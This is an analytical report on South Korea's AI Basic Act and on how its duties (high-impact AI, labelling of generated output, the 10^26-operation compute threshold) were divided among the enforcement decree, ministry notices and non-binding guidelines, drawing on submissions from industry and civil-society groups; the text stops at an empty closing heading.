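# Decree rules or ministry guidelines for Korea's AI Basic Act

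## How the Act's detail was divided among decree, notices and guidelines

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a framework law that supports the country's AI industry and places a short list of duties on companies that supply AI. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December 2024, consolidating 19 bills, according to the OECD's policy database entry, *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It took effect on 22 January 2026. Much of the text covers support for the industry, including research support, training data, data centres, industrial clusters and help for start-ups. Articles 31 to 36 contain the duties. Companies must tell users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI, and must label generated output. High-impact AI is AI in listed fields, such as medical care or hiring, that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights. Its suppliers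 must set up risk management and human supervision, while suppliers of the very largest models must assess and reduce risks. Fines reach at most 30 million won (about $20,000), according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

The Act is brief, and in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen (2026) found little detail in it on how far the duties reach or which company in a supply chain owes them. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which enforces the Act, supplied that detail at three lower levels: a binding presidential decree (the enforcement decree), ministry notices, and ministry guidelines. During 2025, companies, civil society groups and foreign trade bodies argued with the ministry and with one another about how much detail belonged at each level.

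Some of that argument began with who owes the duties. The Act places them on "AI business operators", which can be developers or deployers. A developer builds AI and provides it to others, and a deployer offers a product or service built on a developer's AI. One company can be both, and the Korean law firm Shin & Kim (2026) gives the example of a lender that screens loans with a generative model it developed itself. Users, who receive the product or service, owe nothing under the Act. A hospital or an employer can be a user, while the patient or job applicant whom the output concerns is an affected person.

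CCIA (2025), a US trade association for computer and communications companies, complained that "operator" was too broad and that the Act and the draft decree applied the word inconsistently. It wanted the decree to separate developers' duties from deployers' and to reserve "user" for end users, excluding firms that build AI into their own services. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, instead asked the National Assembly to narrow the definitions in Article 2 and MSIT to write practical rules under them. ITIF's division fits the legal order better, since a decree can spell out who does what under the Act's definitions but cannot replace them.

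### Who makes each layer, and whom it binds

Only the National Assembly can pass or amend an Act, which binds firms, ministries and courts. The *법제업무편람* (2026), a handbook from the Ministry of Government Legislation, which vets draft laws, describes how a government bill becomes law. The responsible ministry drafts the bill, consults other agencies, publishes it for comment and sends it through regulatory and legal review. The Cabinet and the President approve it, the Assembly debates and votes, and the bill then returns to the Cabinet before promulgation.

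An enforcement decree goes through the same stages inside the government but never reaches the Assembly. The government promulgates it after the Cabinet has voted for it and the President has signed it. The 2026 revision took less than two months from draft to approval. MSIT published the draft on 21 May, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), and MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) dates the government's approval to 14 July, a week before the revision was due to take effect. A decree binds both firms and the ministry, and courts apply it as law if it stays within the powers that the Act grants. A firm can hold the ministry to it in a dispute over an order. An affected person has a less direct route. According to DLA Piper, a report or complaint about certain violations of the Act can lead MSIT to investigate.

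The Constitution limits what the Assembly may delegate in this way. Under Article 75, the President may issue decrees on matters that a statute delegates within a concretely defined scope, and on matters necessary to carry out the statute. The Supreme Court of Korea (2000) took "concrete" to mean that the purpose, content and scope of the delegation must be settled in advance. *위임입법의 한계와 법령정비기준*, a study of the limits of delegated legislation by 권 and 서, describes a fairly lenient test. Courts read the delegating clause together with the rest of the statute, and it is enough if anyone can foresee from the statute the outline of what the lower rule will contain. The AI Basic Act has several delegating clauses. One allows a presidential decree to add fields to the list of high-impact AI, according to the English translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence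 and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The list already includes energy, medical care and loan screening, so a reader can roughly foresee what sort of field might be added, and the clause probably passes.

The minister issues a notice (*gosi*) without a Cabinet vote or promulgation. Its legal force depends on whether a law authorises it. The Ministry of Government Legislation's *행정규칙 입안심사 기준*, a standard for drafting and reviewing administrative rules, starts from a 1983 Supreme Court judgment that such rules, whatever they are called, have force only inside the administration. The Supreme Court made an exception in 1989, and the Constitutional Court followed in 1992. Under this exception, when a law authorises an agency to set the law's details and the agency does so in a notice, the notice combines with the parent law and binds the public as law.

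That exception applies only if the notice stays within what the parent law specifically delegated and neither contradicts that law nor makes its requirements stricter. Under the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations, regulatory detail normally belongs in a decree or ordinance, and a notice may contain it only for specialist, technical or minor matters where delegation is unavoidable. Firms and affected persons can rely on a notice that meets these conditions much as they rely on the decree, but only until the minister amends or repeals it.

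The Constitutional Court has already approved delegation from an Act to a decree and from the decree to a notice. In *Regulation for Fair Trade Practices in Newspaper Business Case* (2002), a newspaper seller challenged a Fair Trade Commission notice that capped free papers and gifts at 20 percent of paid circulation. The fair trade statute gave examples of unfair practices and left the categories to a decree, and the decree left rules for particular trades to the Commission. The judges upheld the cap unanimously, reasoning that unfair practices change constantly and that the Assembly could neither foresee them all nor keep amending the statute to catch up. That reasoning suits AI at least as well, but it applies to notices issued under an express delegation, which guidelines lack.

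A guideline explains how to comply, but it does not bind firms or courts, and MSIT can rewrite it at any time. Korean law gives it one indirect effect, which the Ministry of Government Legislation traces to a Constitutional Court decision of 1990 and a Supreme Court judgment of 2014. If an agency applies its own standard for exercising discretion often enough to establish a settled practice, the principles of equal treatment and legitimate expectation oblige it to continue, and departing from the practice without special reason is unlawful. A firm could in time use this against MSIT. In early 2026 it offered firms little protection, because it depends on repeated enforcement and MSIT had put off most investigations and fines for at least a year. It helps a rejected job applicant even less, since the obligation falls on MSIT and not on the company that supplied the hiring tool.

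### The package of September 2025

MSIT released the draft decree on 8 September 2025 and the draft notices and guidelines on 17 September. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025), a law firm memo, describes them as a hierarchy in which each level makes the one above it more specific. The table combines the memo's account with the list of guidelines in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* (2026), a US Commerce Department market note.

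| Layer | Document | What MSIT put there | Does it bind firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement decree | Draft decree | Scope of the Act, support programmes, exceptions to notice and labelling, outline rules on high-impact AI, operator duties and impact assessment, credit for compliance with other laws | Yes |
| Notice | Operator duties | Contents of risk management, explanation plans, user protection, human oversight and records | Yes, within its delegation |
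| Notice | Safety | Which large systems must take safety measures, how to handle risks and incidents, reporting deadlines | Yes, within its delegation |
| Guideline | Identifying high-impact AI | Criteria by sector, worked examples, steps for asking MSIT to confirm a system's status | No |
| Guideline | Operator duties | Practical help in meeting the duties for high-impact AI | No |
| Guideline | Safety | Ways to measure training computation, forms, good practice in testing and monitoring | No |
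| Guideline | Transparency | How to give advance notice and label generated output | No |
| Guideline | Impact assessment | How to assess effects on basic rights | No |

Some firm obligations sat quite low in this structure. According to Baker Botts, the draft safety notice required companies to report within three months of confirmation that a system falls under the safety duties, one month of a material change or new risk, and seven days of a serious incident, and yearly after that. The minister could shorten the seven days to three without asking the Cabinet, though the deadline binds only if a clause in the Act or decree authorises the minister to set it. Deadlines of this kind look technical enough for a notice. The sector criteria for high-impact AI, which MSIT put in a guideline, are a harder case because they help decide whether a company has the heavier duties at all.

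### From the first draft to Presidential Decree No. 36053

MSIT announced on 15 January 2025 that it was drafting the decree, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology announced Enforcement Decree* (2025). Its task force included more than 80 private-sector experts, and by its own count the ministry held 74 meetings to gather opinions. Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion* reported that when MSIT presented the draft to the presidential National AI Strategy Committee on 8 September, it planned to open the formal comment period in October and finish by the end of the year. It missed both dates, and the formal comment period on a revised draft ran from 12 November to 22 December. That procedure covered only the decree. MSIT took comments on the notices and guidelines less formally,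 through a government agency's website, until the day before the Act took effect.

On 24 December MSIT named the five subjects that had drawn the most comment: the definition of operators and the split of duties among them, transparency, safety, the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, and the duties of those who supply it. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) reported that the ministry planned only minor amendments. The government promulgated the decree on 21 January 2026 as Presidential Decree No. 36053, and it took effect with the Act the next day. The ministry published the final versions of the five guidelines at the same time.

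Sources disagree about what the final decree contains. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), an entry in an online tracker of technology rules, is almost certainly wrong to say that everything on transparency, safety, operator duties and enforcement was removed, leaving only start dates and arrangements for the National AI Strategy Committee. The entry cites only Articles 1 to 6 of the supplementary provisions, the closing part of a Korean decree that deals with commencement and transition. Shin & Kim describe the operative articles as law in force: Article 23 on transparency, Article 24 on safety, Articles 25, 27 and 28 on high-impact AI, and Article 29 on domestic representatives for foreign companies. The International Trade Administration also presents the thresholds for domestic representatives to US exporters as law in force. Another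 Digital Policy Alert entry on the same decree mentions an appendix listing digital medical devices, with its own start date, which a decree limited to committee arrangements would probably not need.

The operative articles also closely match the November draft, except that their numbers moved up by one from Article 22 for transparency and Article 23 for safety. The law-firm note in Chambers and Partners' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry* (2026) found the final decree more detailed than that draft and singled out its clarification of which fined companies must appoint a domestic representative. Eichen also wrongly calls the decree and the guidelines together "interpretive rather than legally binding", a description that fits only the guidelines.

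### The ministry's case and the general reply

The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) defended the design in its 12 November press release, *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It said it had put promotion ahead of regulation in view of international trends and the growth of the domestic industry, and had kept to "the minimum necessary requirements". It expected the decree to reduce business risk by making abstract statutory duties concrete. Notices and guidelines would add specific standards, methods and examples. The ministry presented these as a way to clarify duties and avoid the impression that it was quietly expanding regulation.

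Another reason was technical change. The November draft let MSIT add exceptions to the transparency duty by notice as technology developed, and left room to adjust the risk criteria for large models. After consulting the food and drug, financial, nuclear safety, industry and privacy authorities, MSIT also provided that a company taking equivalent measures under another law, such as the one on digital medical products, meets the matching duties under the AI Basic Act. MSIT was to settle the criteria for high-impact AI in each sector with the ministry responsible for that sector.

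The need for flexibility is real, but it is mainly a reason to keep detail out of the Act and a much weaker reason to keep it out of the decree. The Ministry of Government Legislation's own drafting manual, *입법의 필요성 판단과 입법 형식의 선택*, warns that an enacted rule stays in force until someone formally amends or repeals it, and that this rigidity can leave regulation heavier than the problem requires. But the decree's 2026 revision took only two months from published draft to effect, so a ministry that uses a notice or guideline instead saves weeks, perhaps a couple of months. It also avoids the Cabinet vote and the formal comment period, which matter more to critics of rule by notice than speed does.

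Hyunkyung Kim, a professor of IT policy, made this criticism on constitutional grounds in Asia Business Daily's *Indiscriminate ICT Administrative Legislation Undermining Constitutional Separation of Powers*, written before the Assembly passed the AI Basic Act. Kim argued that rules restricting rights need open parliamentary debate, but that ministries have taken to settling contested technology questions in notices and guidelines. One example is MSIT's own notice on the fees that telecoms networks pay each other. The statute gave the ministry no detailed standard for calculating the fees, reviewers classed the notice as unimportant, and the dispute over them went on. Another is the Fair Trade Commission's guideline on advertising endorsements, which applied to individual celebrities although the statute covers only businesses. This second example bears directly on MSIT's assurance that guidelines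 merely clarify. A guideline cannot lawfully add a duty, but a company may well comply with one from its regulator without contesting it.

Firms' practical complaint is that a rule the ministry can rewrite alone is a poor basis for designing a product. The transparency guideline changed more than any other between September and January, according to Chambers and Partners. The final version allows more flexible labels for output that stays inside a service than for output that users download or share. Companies gained from that change, but MSIT can reverse it and had already planned a task force to start reviewing the Act and the guidelines in February 2026. Industry still did not want fewer guidelines. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」시행령(안)* (2025), the software industry's submission on the draft decree, recalls an earlier request for more specifics and more detailed guidance so that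 companies could comply predictably.

Affected persons had a stronger reason to want rules in the decree, because they cannot invoke a guideline against a company. Fifteen organisations, including digital rights groups, unions and consumer bodies, pressed this point on 29 December in Korean CSOs' *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*. They backed the Commission's findings that the draft decree failed to specify the fields of high-impact AI, although the Act had delegated that task, and that the operators' duties made no provision for job applicants, patients or loan applicants. The Commission also wanted the draft's exceptions to MSIT's duty to investigate deleted, because nothing in the Act authorised a decree to create them. It asked that human rights experts help the ministry and industry write the guidelines.

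## Deciding what counts as high-impact AI and what its operators must do

The Act defines high-impact AI, the enforcement decree lists what MSIT must consider when a case is in doubt, and a guideline gives the sector criteria and worked examples. The decree's provisions on high-impact AI are Articles 24, 26 and 27 in the 2025 drafts and Articles 25, 27 and 28 in the final text.

### The test

Under Article 2(4) of the Act, an AI system is high-impact only if it has a significant effect and is used in a listed field. CSET's translation lists ten fields. Six concern health and physical systems: energy supply, drinking water, health care services, medical devices, nuclear facilities and transport. The other four concern how institutions treat people: biometric analysis in criminal investigations, evaluations such as hiring and loan screening, public bodies' decisions on matters such as eligibility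 for services, and the assessment of pupils up to secondary school. A program that books a hospital's meeting rooms does not qualify because its effect is not significant, and even a harmful system does not qualify if its field is unlisted.

MSIT did not use the power to add fields by decree in the November draft, and Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) mentions no added field in its outline of the decree in force. The National Human Rights Commission wanted the decree at least to add systems that other countries prohibit, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Act permits additions but does not require them, so the omission was probably lawful. But the Commission was right to direct its request at the decree, because a guideline cannot add a field.

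Some of the listed fields are much vaguer than others. The Act defines energy supply and drinking water by reference to other statutes, but it lists hiring and loans only as examples of judgments that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations. An insurer's tool for refusing cover might also fit that description.

For doubtful cases, Article 24 of the September draft required the minister to consider the field of use and its particular features, and the effect, severity and frequency of risks to life, safety and basic rights. The minister also had to consider the operator's own review, any advice from an expert committee and other data that MSIT prescribed. The draft gave these factors no weights or minimum values, so it did not settle, for instance, how to compare a rare but grave risk with a frequent but smaller one. In practice, these decisions therefore depend heavily on the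 guideline's sector criteria.

Foreign trade bodies worried most about general-purpose AI. CCIA wanted Article 24 to cover only systems that the supplier intended for use in a listed field. BSA wanted the decree to state that the duties apply to a finished system used for a particular purpose, not to the underlying model. The Act already largely matches BSA's position, since it defines high-impact AI as systems used in the listed fields. CCIA's version would narrow the category further, because it could exclude a general-purpose system that a customer used for hiring against the developer's wishes.

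### Asking MSIT for confirmation

Article 33 of the Act requires operators to check whether a product is high-impact AI before they offer it. An operator may then ask MSIT to confirm the answer, attaching documents such as a description of the service. Only operators can use this procedure, so an employer buying a tool, or an applicant whom the tool rejected, cannot use it to find out whether the tool is high-impact.

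Under the September draft, the minister had 30 days to reply and could extend this by up to 30 days for a complex or important product. An operator that disagreed had 10 days to request a re-examination, with reasons and supporting material. The minister then had to consult the expert committee, a step that was optional in the first round, and reply within 30 days.

CCIA calculated that a company could wait up to 90 days for the ministry's reply, and it proposed two remedies. One was a faster reply, for example within 15 days, for systems that are clearly unlikely to qualify as high-impact. The other was protection from liability for a company that goes ahead on a reasonable judgment that later proves wrong. The draft had no such protection, so a company could be in breach while the ministry was still considering its request. But protecting the company would leave patients or job applicants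 without the Act's safeguards during those months.

MSIT's practical response to companies was the grace period and a help desk for questions about the Act. Both temporarily reduce the consequences of a wrong guess, although the duties apply throughout.

### The operators' duties

Article 34 of the Act requires a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the AI, measures to protect users, human supervision, and documents showing that the operator has done all this. According to Shin & Kim, the decree in force requires operators to keep the documents for five years. Operators must also post the main points of the two plans, the user protection measures and the supervisor's name and contact details on their premises or website, but they may leave out trade secrets.

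CCIA argued that the publication rule goes beyond the Act, which does not require companies to publish internal risk policies. It wanted publication only "where appropriate", with exemptions for personal data, commercially sensitive information and security details. The ministry could still read the full documents in confidence. CCIA's legal objection is serious because a decree cannot create a duty that has no basis in the Act. MSIT's best defence is that the rule covers a summary of measures the Act already requires. Publication also lets a job applicant learn something about a hiring tool without the employer's help. MSIT kept the rule in the final decree.

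The Human Rights Commission, by contrast, found the duties too light and wanted operators to keep records for ten years, but MSIT stayed with five. In Kim's interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), Chang Yeo-kyung, director of the Institute for Digital Rights, a Korean civil society group, used the case of the chatbot Iruda to explain why records matter. When the privacy regulator investigated Iruda, it asked the developer how many people in its data were under 14. The company replied that it did not know and kept no record.

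BSA's main complaint about Article 26 concerned a clause that MSIT wrote to help deployers. If a developer has taken all or some of the first three measures (the two plans and user protection) for a system, and the deployer that receives it makes no significant change to its functions, the clause treats the deployer as having met its duties under Article 34(1). Read literally, the clause would release the deployer from all five measures, including human supervision and record-keeping, even if the developer had taken only some of the first three.

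The draft guidelines were narrower. As BSA quotes them, one described the clause as a way to spare deployers from repeating some duties. Another called for deployers to identify risks in the setting where people actually use the system, and to keep that assessment current with accident reports, complaints and repair records. BSA asked MSIT to delete the clause and follow the guidelines' division of work. It argued that only the deployer knows the setting, and that nobody could tell whether ordinary fine-tuning (further training of a model) would count as a significant change.

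BSA was right about the clause, but deleting it, as BSA proposed, would have left the division of duties in a non-binding document. A better amendment would have credited deployers only with measures the developer had actually taken. CCIA's rewrite of Article 26, by contrast, kept the clause and put the publication and record-keeping duties on deployers alone. BSA had already asked for the deletion in its October 2025 submission, but MSIT's November draft kept the clause and renumbered it from Article 26(2) to 26(3). The final decree closely follows that draft, so the clause probably survived.

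The decree gives credit for equivalent measures taken under other laws. Suppliers of hiring tools are less likely to benefit from this rule, because MSIT named no labour authority among those it consulted on it.

An impact assessment examines in advance how a high-impact system may affect people's basic rights. It is voluntary, though public agencies must give priority consideration to products that have been through one. Chang objected that MSIT's draft rules confined the assessment to rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, leaving out labour and health rights. The Human Rights Commission wanted assessments to check the system's intended purpose and operators to repeat them before any significant change of function. It also asked for a legal basis for public bodies to demand the supporting documents.

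In its October submission, BSA also worried that outside certification would become compulsory and expose confidential data to auditors. Under Article 30(3) of the Act, suppliers of high-impact AI need only make an effort to obtain verification or certification, so BSA's concern was how MSIT might use its power to set standards.

### A CV-screening tool

Suppose one firm builds a tool that scores CVs, a second firm sells it under its own name, and an employer uses the scores to choose whom to interview. The table shows which layer contains the answer to each question.

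| Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is hiring a listed field? | Yes | Act |
| Is this tool high-impact AI? | Probably, if a low score usually ends an application | Act for the standard, decree for the factors, guideline for sector criteria and examples |
| Who owes the duties? | The builder as developer and the seller as deployer; the employer is a user and owes none | Act |
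| Must the builder and seller publish anything? | Yes, the main points of their measures and a contact person | Decree |
| Can the seller rely on the builder's work? | Yes, if it makes no significant change to the tool's functions | Decree, in the drafts' wording |
| What if the seller builds the tool itself on a general-purpose model? | The seller counts as the developer of a high-impact system | Guideline, in draft |
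| Does a human final decision take the tool out of the category? | Not automatically | The Act and decree have no such exception, so the weight of human review is left to the guideline and to confirmation |
| Can a rejected applicant make the employer explain the score? | Not under this Act | Act |

CCIA wanted the decree to say that a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact use beyond what the developer intended. MSIT's draft guideline already treated a company that builds a general-purpose model into its own system in much the same way. The two therefore agreed on most of the substance, but a model developer could rely on the rule against MSIT only if it were in binding text.

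It is less certain whether a tool counts as high-impact when a person makes the final decision. The Act's definition of an AI system includes predictions and recommendations as well as decisions, so it covers a tool that gives a manager a score to read before choosing. MSIT might still find that careful human review makes the risk less severe or less frequent. But it would be odd if a manager's signature alone removed a tool from the high-impact category, because human supervision is one of the duties that apply to tools in that category. Chang described this problem in the EU's data protection law, where a rule on fully automated decisions stopped applying if a person played even a small part. The EU's later directive on platform work dropped the word "fully".

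Korean employers already use such tools with little understanding of the results. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights* (2026), Chang described applicants who receive a "level 2" rating that neither they nor the employer can explain. In the earlier interview, Chang described a public body that was asked why it had rejected someone and replied only that its supplier's system had given the person a B.

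### Employers, hospitals and the people affected

Civil society groups objected to the Act before there was a decree. In April 2025 they sent MSIT a joint submission asking it to widen the high-impact category, add safeguards and include people they recommended among the drafters, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). After the November draft, Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea: Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* that civil society called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while people in industry thought it would harm competitiveness.

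Several of the Korean CSOs' complaints were about detail that the decree could have supplied. Under the drafts, a deployer could ask the developer for the data it needed, but the developer only had to try to help. The CSOs backed the Commission's call to require developers to cooperate. They also objected to the exemption for defence and national security. The draft let the heads of the intelligence service, the defence ministry and the police designate exempt systems, and the Commission wanted the National AI Strategy Committee to deliberate on those choices.

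Their largest complaint, about employers and hospitals, mostly concerns the Act itself. Chang gave the example of a hospital that buys a diagnostic system which the telecoms company KT has adapted from a foreign developer's model. The duties apply to KT but not to the hospital, so a patient with a wrong diagnosis cannot use the Act to demand an explanation from the hospital. According to Chang, the EU's AI Act would require the hospital to provide an explanation and give documents to regulators.

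Chang blamed MSIT's lower-level rules for this gap, but the exemption of users comes from the Act itself. MSIT has some influence over where the line between users and deployers falls. A broad reading of "deployer" might cover some hospitals that offer AI-based services to patients, but it would hardly cover an employer that only consults a score.

The lack of rights for affected persons is also a matter for the Assembly. Chang welcomed the Act's inclusion of affected persons in its definitions and basic principles, and its provision for impact assessments. But the Act has no procedure for obtaining an explanation or challenging a result, as Chang told the Heinrich Böll Foundation. Chang wanted people to know when a system is applied to them and to be able to contest its results and refuse its use. A decree could require operators to prepare explanations that a job applicant would understand,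 but it could not easily give the applicant a claim against an employer on whom the Act places no duty. Chang therefore proposed separate legislation for fields such as health care and employment.

Chang had seen how hard it is to prove harm without access to records. The Ministry of Justice had run a project to track suspicious behaviour at airports, and its contractors trained their systems on about 170 million immigration records. After a public campaign stopped the project, complainants went to the Constitutional Court, but they could not find out whether their own data had been used because the state would not confirm it. The Court dismissed the case in 2026 because the project had ended.

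MSIT responded to the charge of exclusion by saying that the draft reflected the views of civic groups as well as industry, experts and other ministries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment Until December 22*. The fifteen organisations doubted this, noting that MSIT held an explanatory session two days after comments closed. They inferred that the session was for industry, though they did not know what anyone had said there. The final decree is stronger evidence for their view, because it kept the five-year period and, according to Shin & Kim's outline, still refers to protecting users.

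### What companies wanted

*AI 기본법에 따른 혁신과 규제 사이의 방향* (전, 2025), a report for the Center for Free Enterprise, a market-oriented think tank, found that Korean companies welcomed a legal standard because it removed some uncertainty, and that they expected more state support. But they worried that "high-impact" was vague enough for the ministry to apply it widely, which would increase the burden on business. ITIF, in the United States, made a related criticism that the designation would add paperwork without making companies more accountable.

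Vagueness and cost call for different remedies. A more detailed guideline can help a company that worries about whether its system counts as high-impact, and BSA praised the September package for its specific guidance on what high-impact AI means and what each operator must do. MSIT addressed this concern with worked examples and the confirmation procedure. Neither helps a company that already knows its hiring tool is covered and objects to the expense. To that objection, MSIT responded with the credit for work done by developers or under other laws, and said it had kept the requirements to a minimum.

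CCIA and the Human Rights Commission both wanted their changes written into the decree, where they would be binding. CCIA drafted amendments that would have narrowed the test, sped up the procedure and limited publication, while the Commission wanted to widen the category and protect people who are not customers. Both also accused MSIT of exceeding the Act, CCIA over the duty to publish and the Commission over the exceptions to investigations.

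## Labelling, the compute threshold and foreign companies' objections

The high-impact duties depend mainly on where people use a system. The transparency and safety duties in Articles 31 and 32 of the Act depend more on the technology. The decree sets out the details of these duties in its Articles 23 and 24, and the tests for domestic representatives in its Article 29. Each of these decree articles was numbered one lower in the 2025 drafts.

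### What Article 31 requires

Under Article 31(1), operators must tell users in advance that a product or service runs on generative or high-impact AI. Article 31(2) requires them to label output as produced by generative AI. Article 31(3) covers deepfakes, meaning synthetic sound, images or video that is hard to tell from reality, and requires a notice or label that users can clearly recognise. According to Shin & Kim, MSIT can fine a company for failing to give advance notice, but responds to unlabelled output by ordering the company to correct it.

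Under the decree, a company can give advance notice on the product itself, in a contract or terms of use, on the screen, or where it provides the service. Its deepfake labels must take account of the main users' age, physical abilities and social circumstances. The decree also lifts all or part of the notice and labelling duties where the use of AI is obvious, or where a company uses AI only for internal business.

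The September draft had a further exception, which CCIA summarised as covering other cases that the minister defines in view of the product or technology. Shin & Kim list only the first two exceptions for the decree in force, but this one is probably in it too, because MSIT kept it in November. It lets the ministry lighten the duties quickly and restore them just as quickly.

BSA wanted another exception in the decree itself, for edits that don't change the content's meaning. Its examples were a photographer who uses AI to blur number plates and a journalist who uses it to caption a press conference. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for standard editing. MSIT could grant BSA's exception by notice if it kept the power to do so.

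The final transparency guideline, as Shin & Kim describe it, specifies where the label goes. In a chatbot, an opening notice or a permanent logo is enough. A game can identify an AI character through its name or first line, and a document-drafting tool needs a logo and a notice before use but no label on each text. Once a user downloads or shares the output, the file itself needs a mark, such as a line in a document's header, a comment in program code or a spoken statement at the start of a recording. A deepfake video needs a visible sign for its full length, although Article 31(3) lets operators label artistic works in a way that does not disturb the audience.

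### An image generator that relies on C2PA metadata

C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is a technical standard for recording a file's origin in its metadata. Software can read the record, but a person looking at the picture cannot see it. Suppose an image generator writes this record into every picture and adds no other mark, and its supplier has already given advance notice in the terms of use.

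The September draft decree allowed operators to mark output in a format that either people or machines could read, so metadata alone would have met Article 31(2). In November MSIT changed this so that an operator could either use a mark that people can perceive, or use a machine-readable mark and also tell people at least once, for example by text or voice, that generative AI had made the output.

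BSA asked the ministry to restore the September wording, arguing that the change had turned an alternative into an additional duty. It also said "at least once" was hard to apply to a service that generates content continuously or in conversation, and warned that users would tire of repeated notices. Its main legal argument was that the November text contradicted the draft transparency guideline, which accepted invisible marks that software can verify and listed C2PA metadata as one way to comply. BSA had welcomed this in October.

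The contradiction arose because MSIT had written the guideline to accompany the September decree. MSIT could have removed it by changing either document, and chose to change the guideline. The final decree keeps the November rule. The final guideline places the notice at the moment of download, which partly answers BSA's question about timing.

| Version | Ordinary generated picture | Picture that is hard to tell from reality |
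|---|---|---|
| September draft decree and guideline | Metadata is enough | Metadata is apparently enough |
| November draft decree | Metadata plus at least one notice | Unclear, because the draft still allowed labels that users check with software |
| Final decree and guideline, inside the service | A notice on the screen is enough | A label on the screen or picture that users clearly recognise |
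| Final decree and guideline, after download | Metadata plus a notice at download, or a visible mark | A visible mark on the picture |

The notice at download, added in November, does little for the people most likely to be misled. It reaches the person who has just used an image generator and almost certainly knows that AI made the picture. People who see the picture later receive only the metadata. BSA was therefore right that the notice is largely redundant, but the same reasoning favours a visible mark over metadata alone.

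Realistic pictures need a visible mark, but the guideline makes this clearer than the decree does. According to Shin & Kim's summary, the decree in force still refers to deepfake labels that users can perceive "visually, audibly, or via software", while the guideline rules out machine-readable marks for deepfakes. A company might object that MSIT has used a non-binding document to remove an option in the decree. The objection is probably weak, because Article 31(3) requires a label that users can clearly recognise, and a label is hardly clear if users must first find and run a checking tool to detect it. Still, MSIT could have avoided the argument by stating the exclusion in the decree.

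### Who has to apply the label

The draft guideline placed the transparency duties on the company that supplies the final product or service to users. BSA approved because this spared developers whose models reach the public only through other companies' products. CCIA wanted a similar result in binding text and proposed replacing "AI business entity" with "deployer" in the decree's rule on advance notice. But a developer that sells directly to the public could then have argued that the rule no longer covered it. Shin & Kim give OpenAI's ChatGPT as an example of a developer's system.

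CCIA also complained that Articles 31(2) and 31(3) could require two labels on the same output, and asked MSIT to accept one clear label for both. The November draft largely met this request. Its rule on how to mark generated output did not apply where the operator had already labelled a deepfake in a way that users clearly recognise.

In December BSA went further, asking that the deepfake duty apply only to content released to the public and fall on whoever publishes or distributes it. A publisher knows the context and can judge whether viewers might mistake a picture for a real one, while the supplier of the tool often cannot. The argument is sensible, but the decree could not adopt it because the Act places duties only on operators. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora, or a film company that uses AI to make an actor look younger, is a user under the Act, so moving the duty from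 operators to publishers would have left nobody bound by it.

According to Shin & Kim, there is no legal basis for penalising non-operators who remove a watermark while distributing content. A bill in the National Assembly would partly fill this gap in the Act by amending the statute on information and communications networks to require those who publish advertisements to label them.

### How the compute threshold works

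Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training computation reaches a threshold set by decree. MSIT set the threshold at 10^26 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). Operators of systems that reach it must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system and send the results to MSIT.

These safety duties are separate from the duties for high-impact AI, and a system can fall under both, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out. BSA conflated the two when it objected that a compute test treats every heavily trained model as high-impact. A large model used only to write fiction could reach the threshold without being high-impact, and a small hiring tool could be high-impact even if it is far below the threshold.

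The threshold of 10^26 operations is a cumulative total. Several documents, including those of Stimson Center and BSA and an English version of the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release, instead give it as a rate, in operations per second. No existing computer performs 10^26 operations per second, but a cluster of chips that sustains 10^20 per second reaches a total of 10^26 in a little under 12 days. Cooley, a US law firm, correctly describes the threshold as cumulative.

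A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training computation as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text from which the model learns. For each token, each parameter needs about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. A model with 10^12 parameters, trained on 2 × 10^13 tokens, therefore needs:

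6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations

This is 20 percent above the threshold. With 1.6 × 10^13 tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, just below it. The formula covers the main training run, so how later fine-tuning is counted could decide a borderline case. The September draft left the calculation method to a ministry notice. That is reasonable for a technical matter like this, though the notice can in effect move the threshold for some companies.

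CCIA objected to using computation as a measure of risk at all, because more efficient training gives models similar abilities with less computation. Its example was DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024. DeepSeek's published figures, about 37 billion parameters in use for each token and 14.8 trillion tokens, imply roughly 3.3 × 10^24 training operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The example shows that a capable model can fall outside the safety duties. BSA added that the threshold would quickly become outdated and that repeated changes would make it hard for companies to plan investment.

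Both groups also wanted the test to apply to models instead of systems. BSA pointed out that one language model can be part of hundreds of systems, from translation to coding tools. CCIA feared that each system would need its own risk assessment, and it asked the ministry to exclude fine-tuned versions explicitly. The practical concern is sound, but Article 32 refers to AI systems and their cumulative training computation. MSIT could set the threshold and explain how to count computation, and perhaps let companies reuse an assessment. Dropping the computation criterion, or replacing "systems" with "models", would have required amending the Act.

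### The other criteria for safety duties

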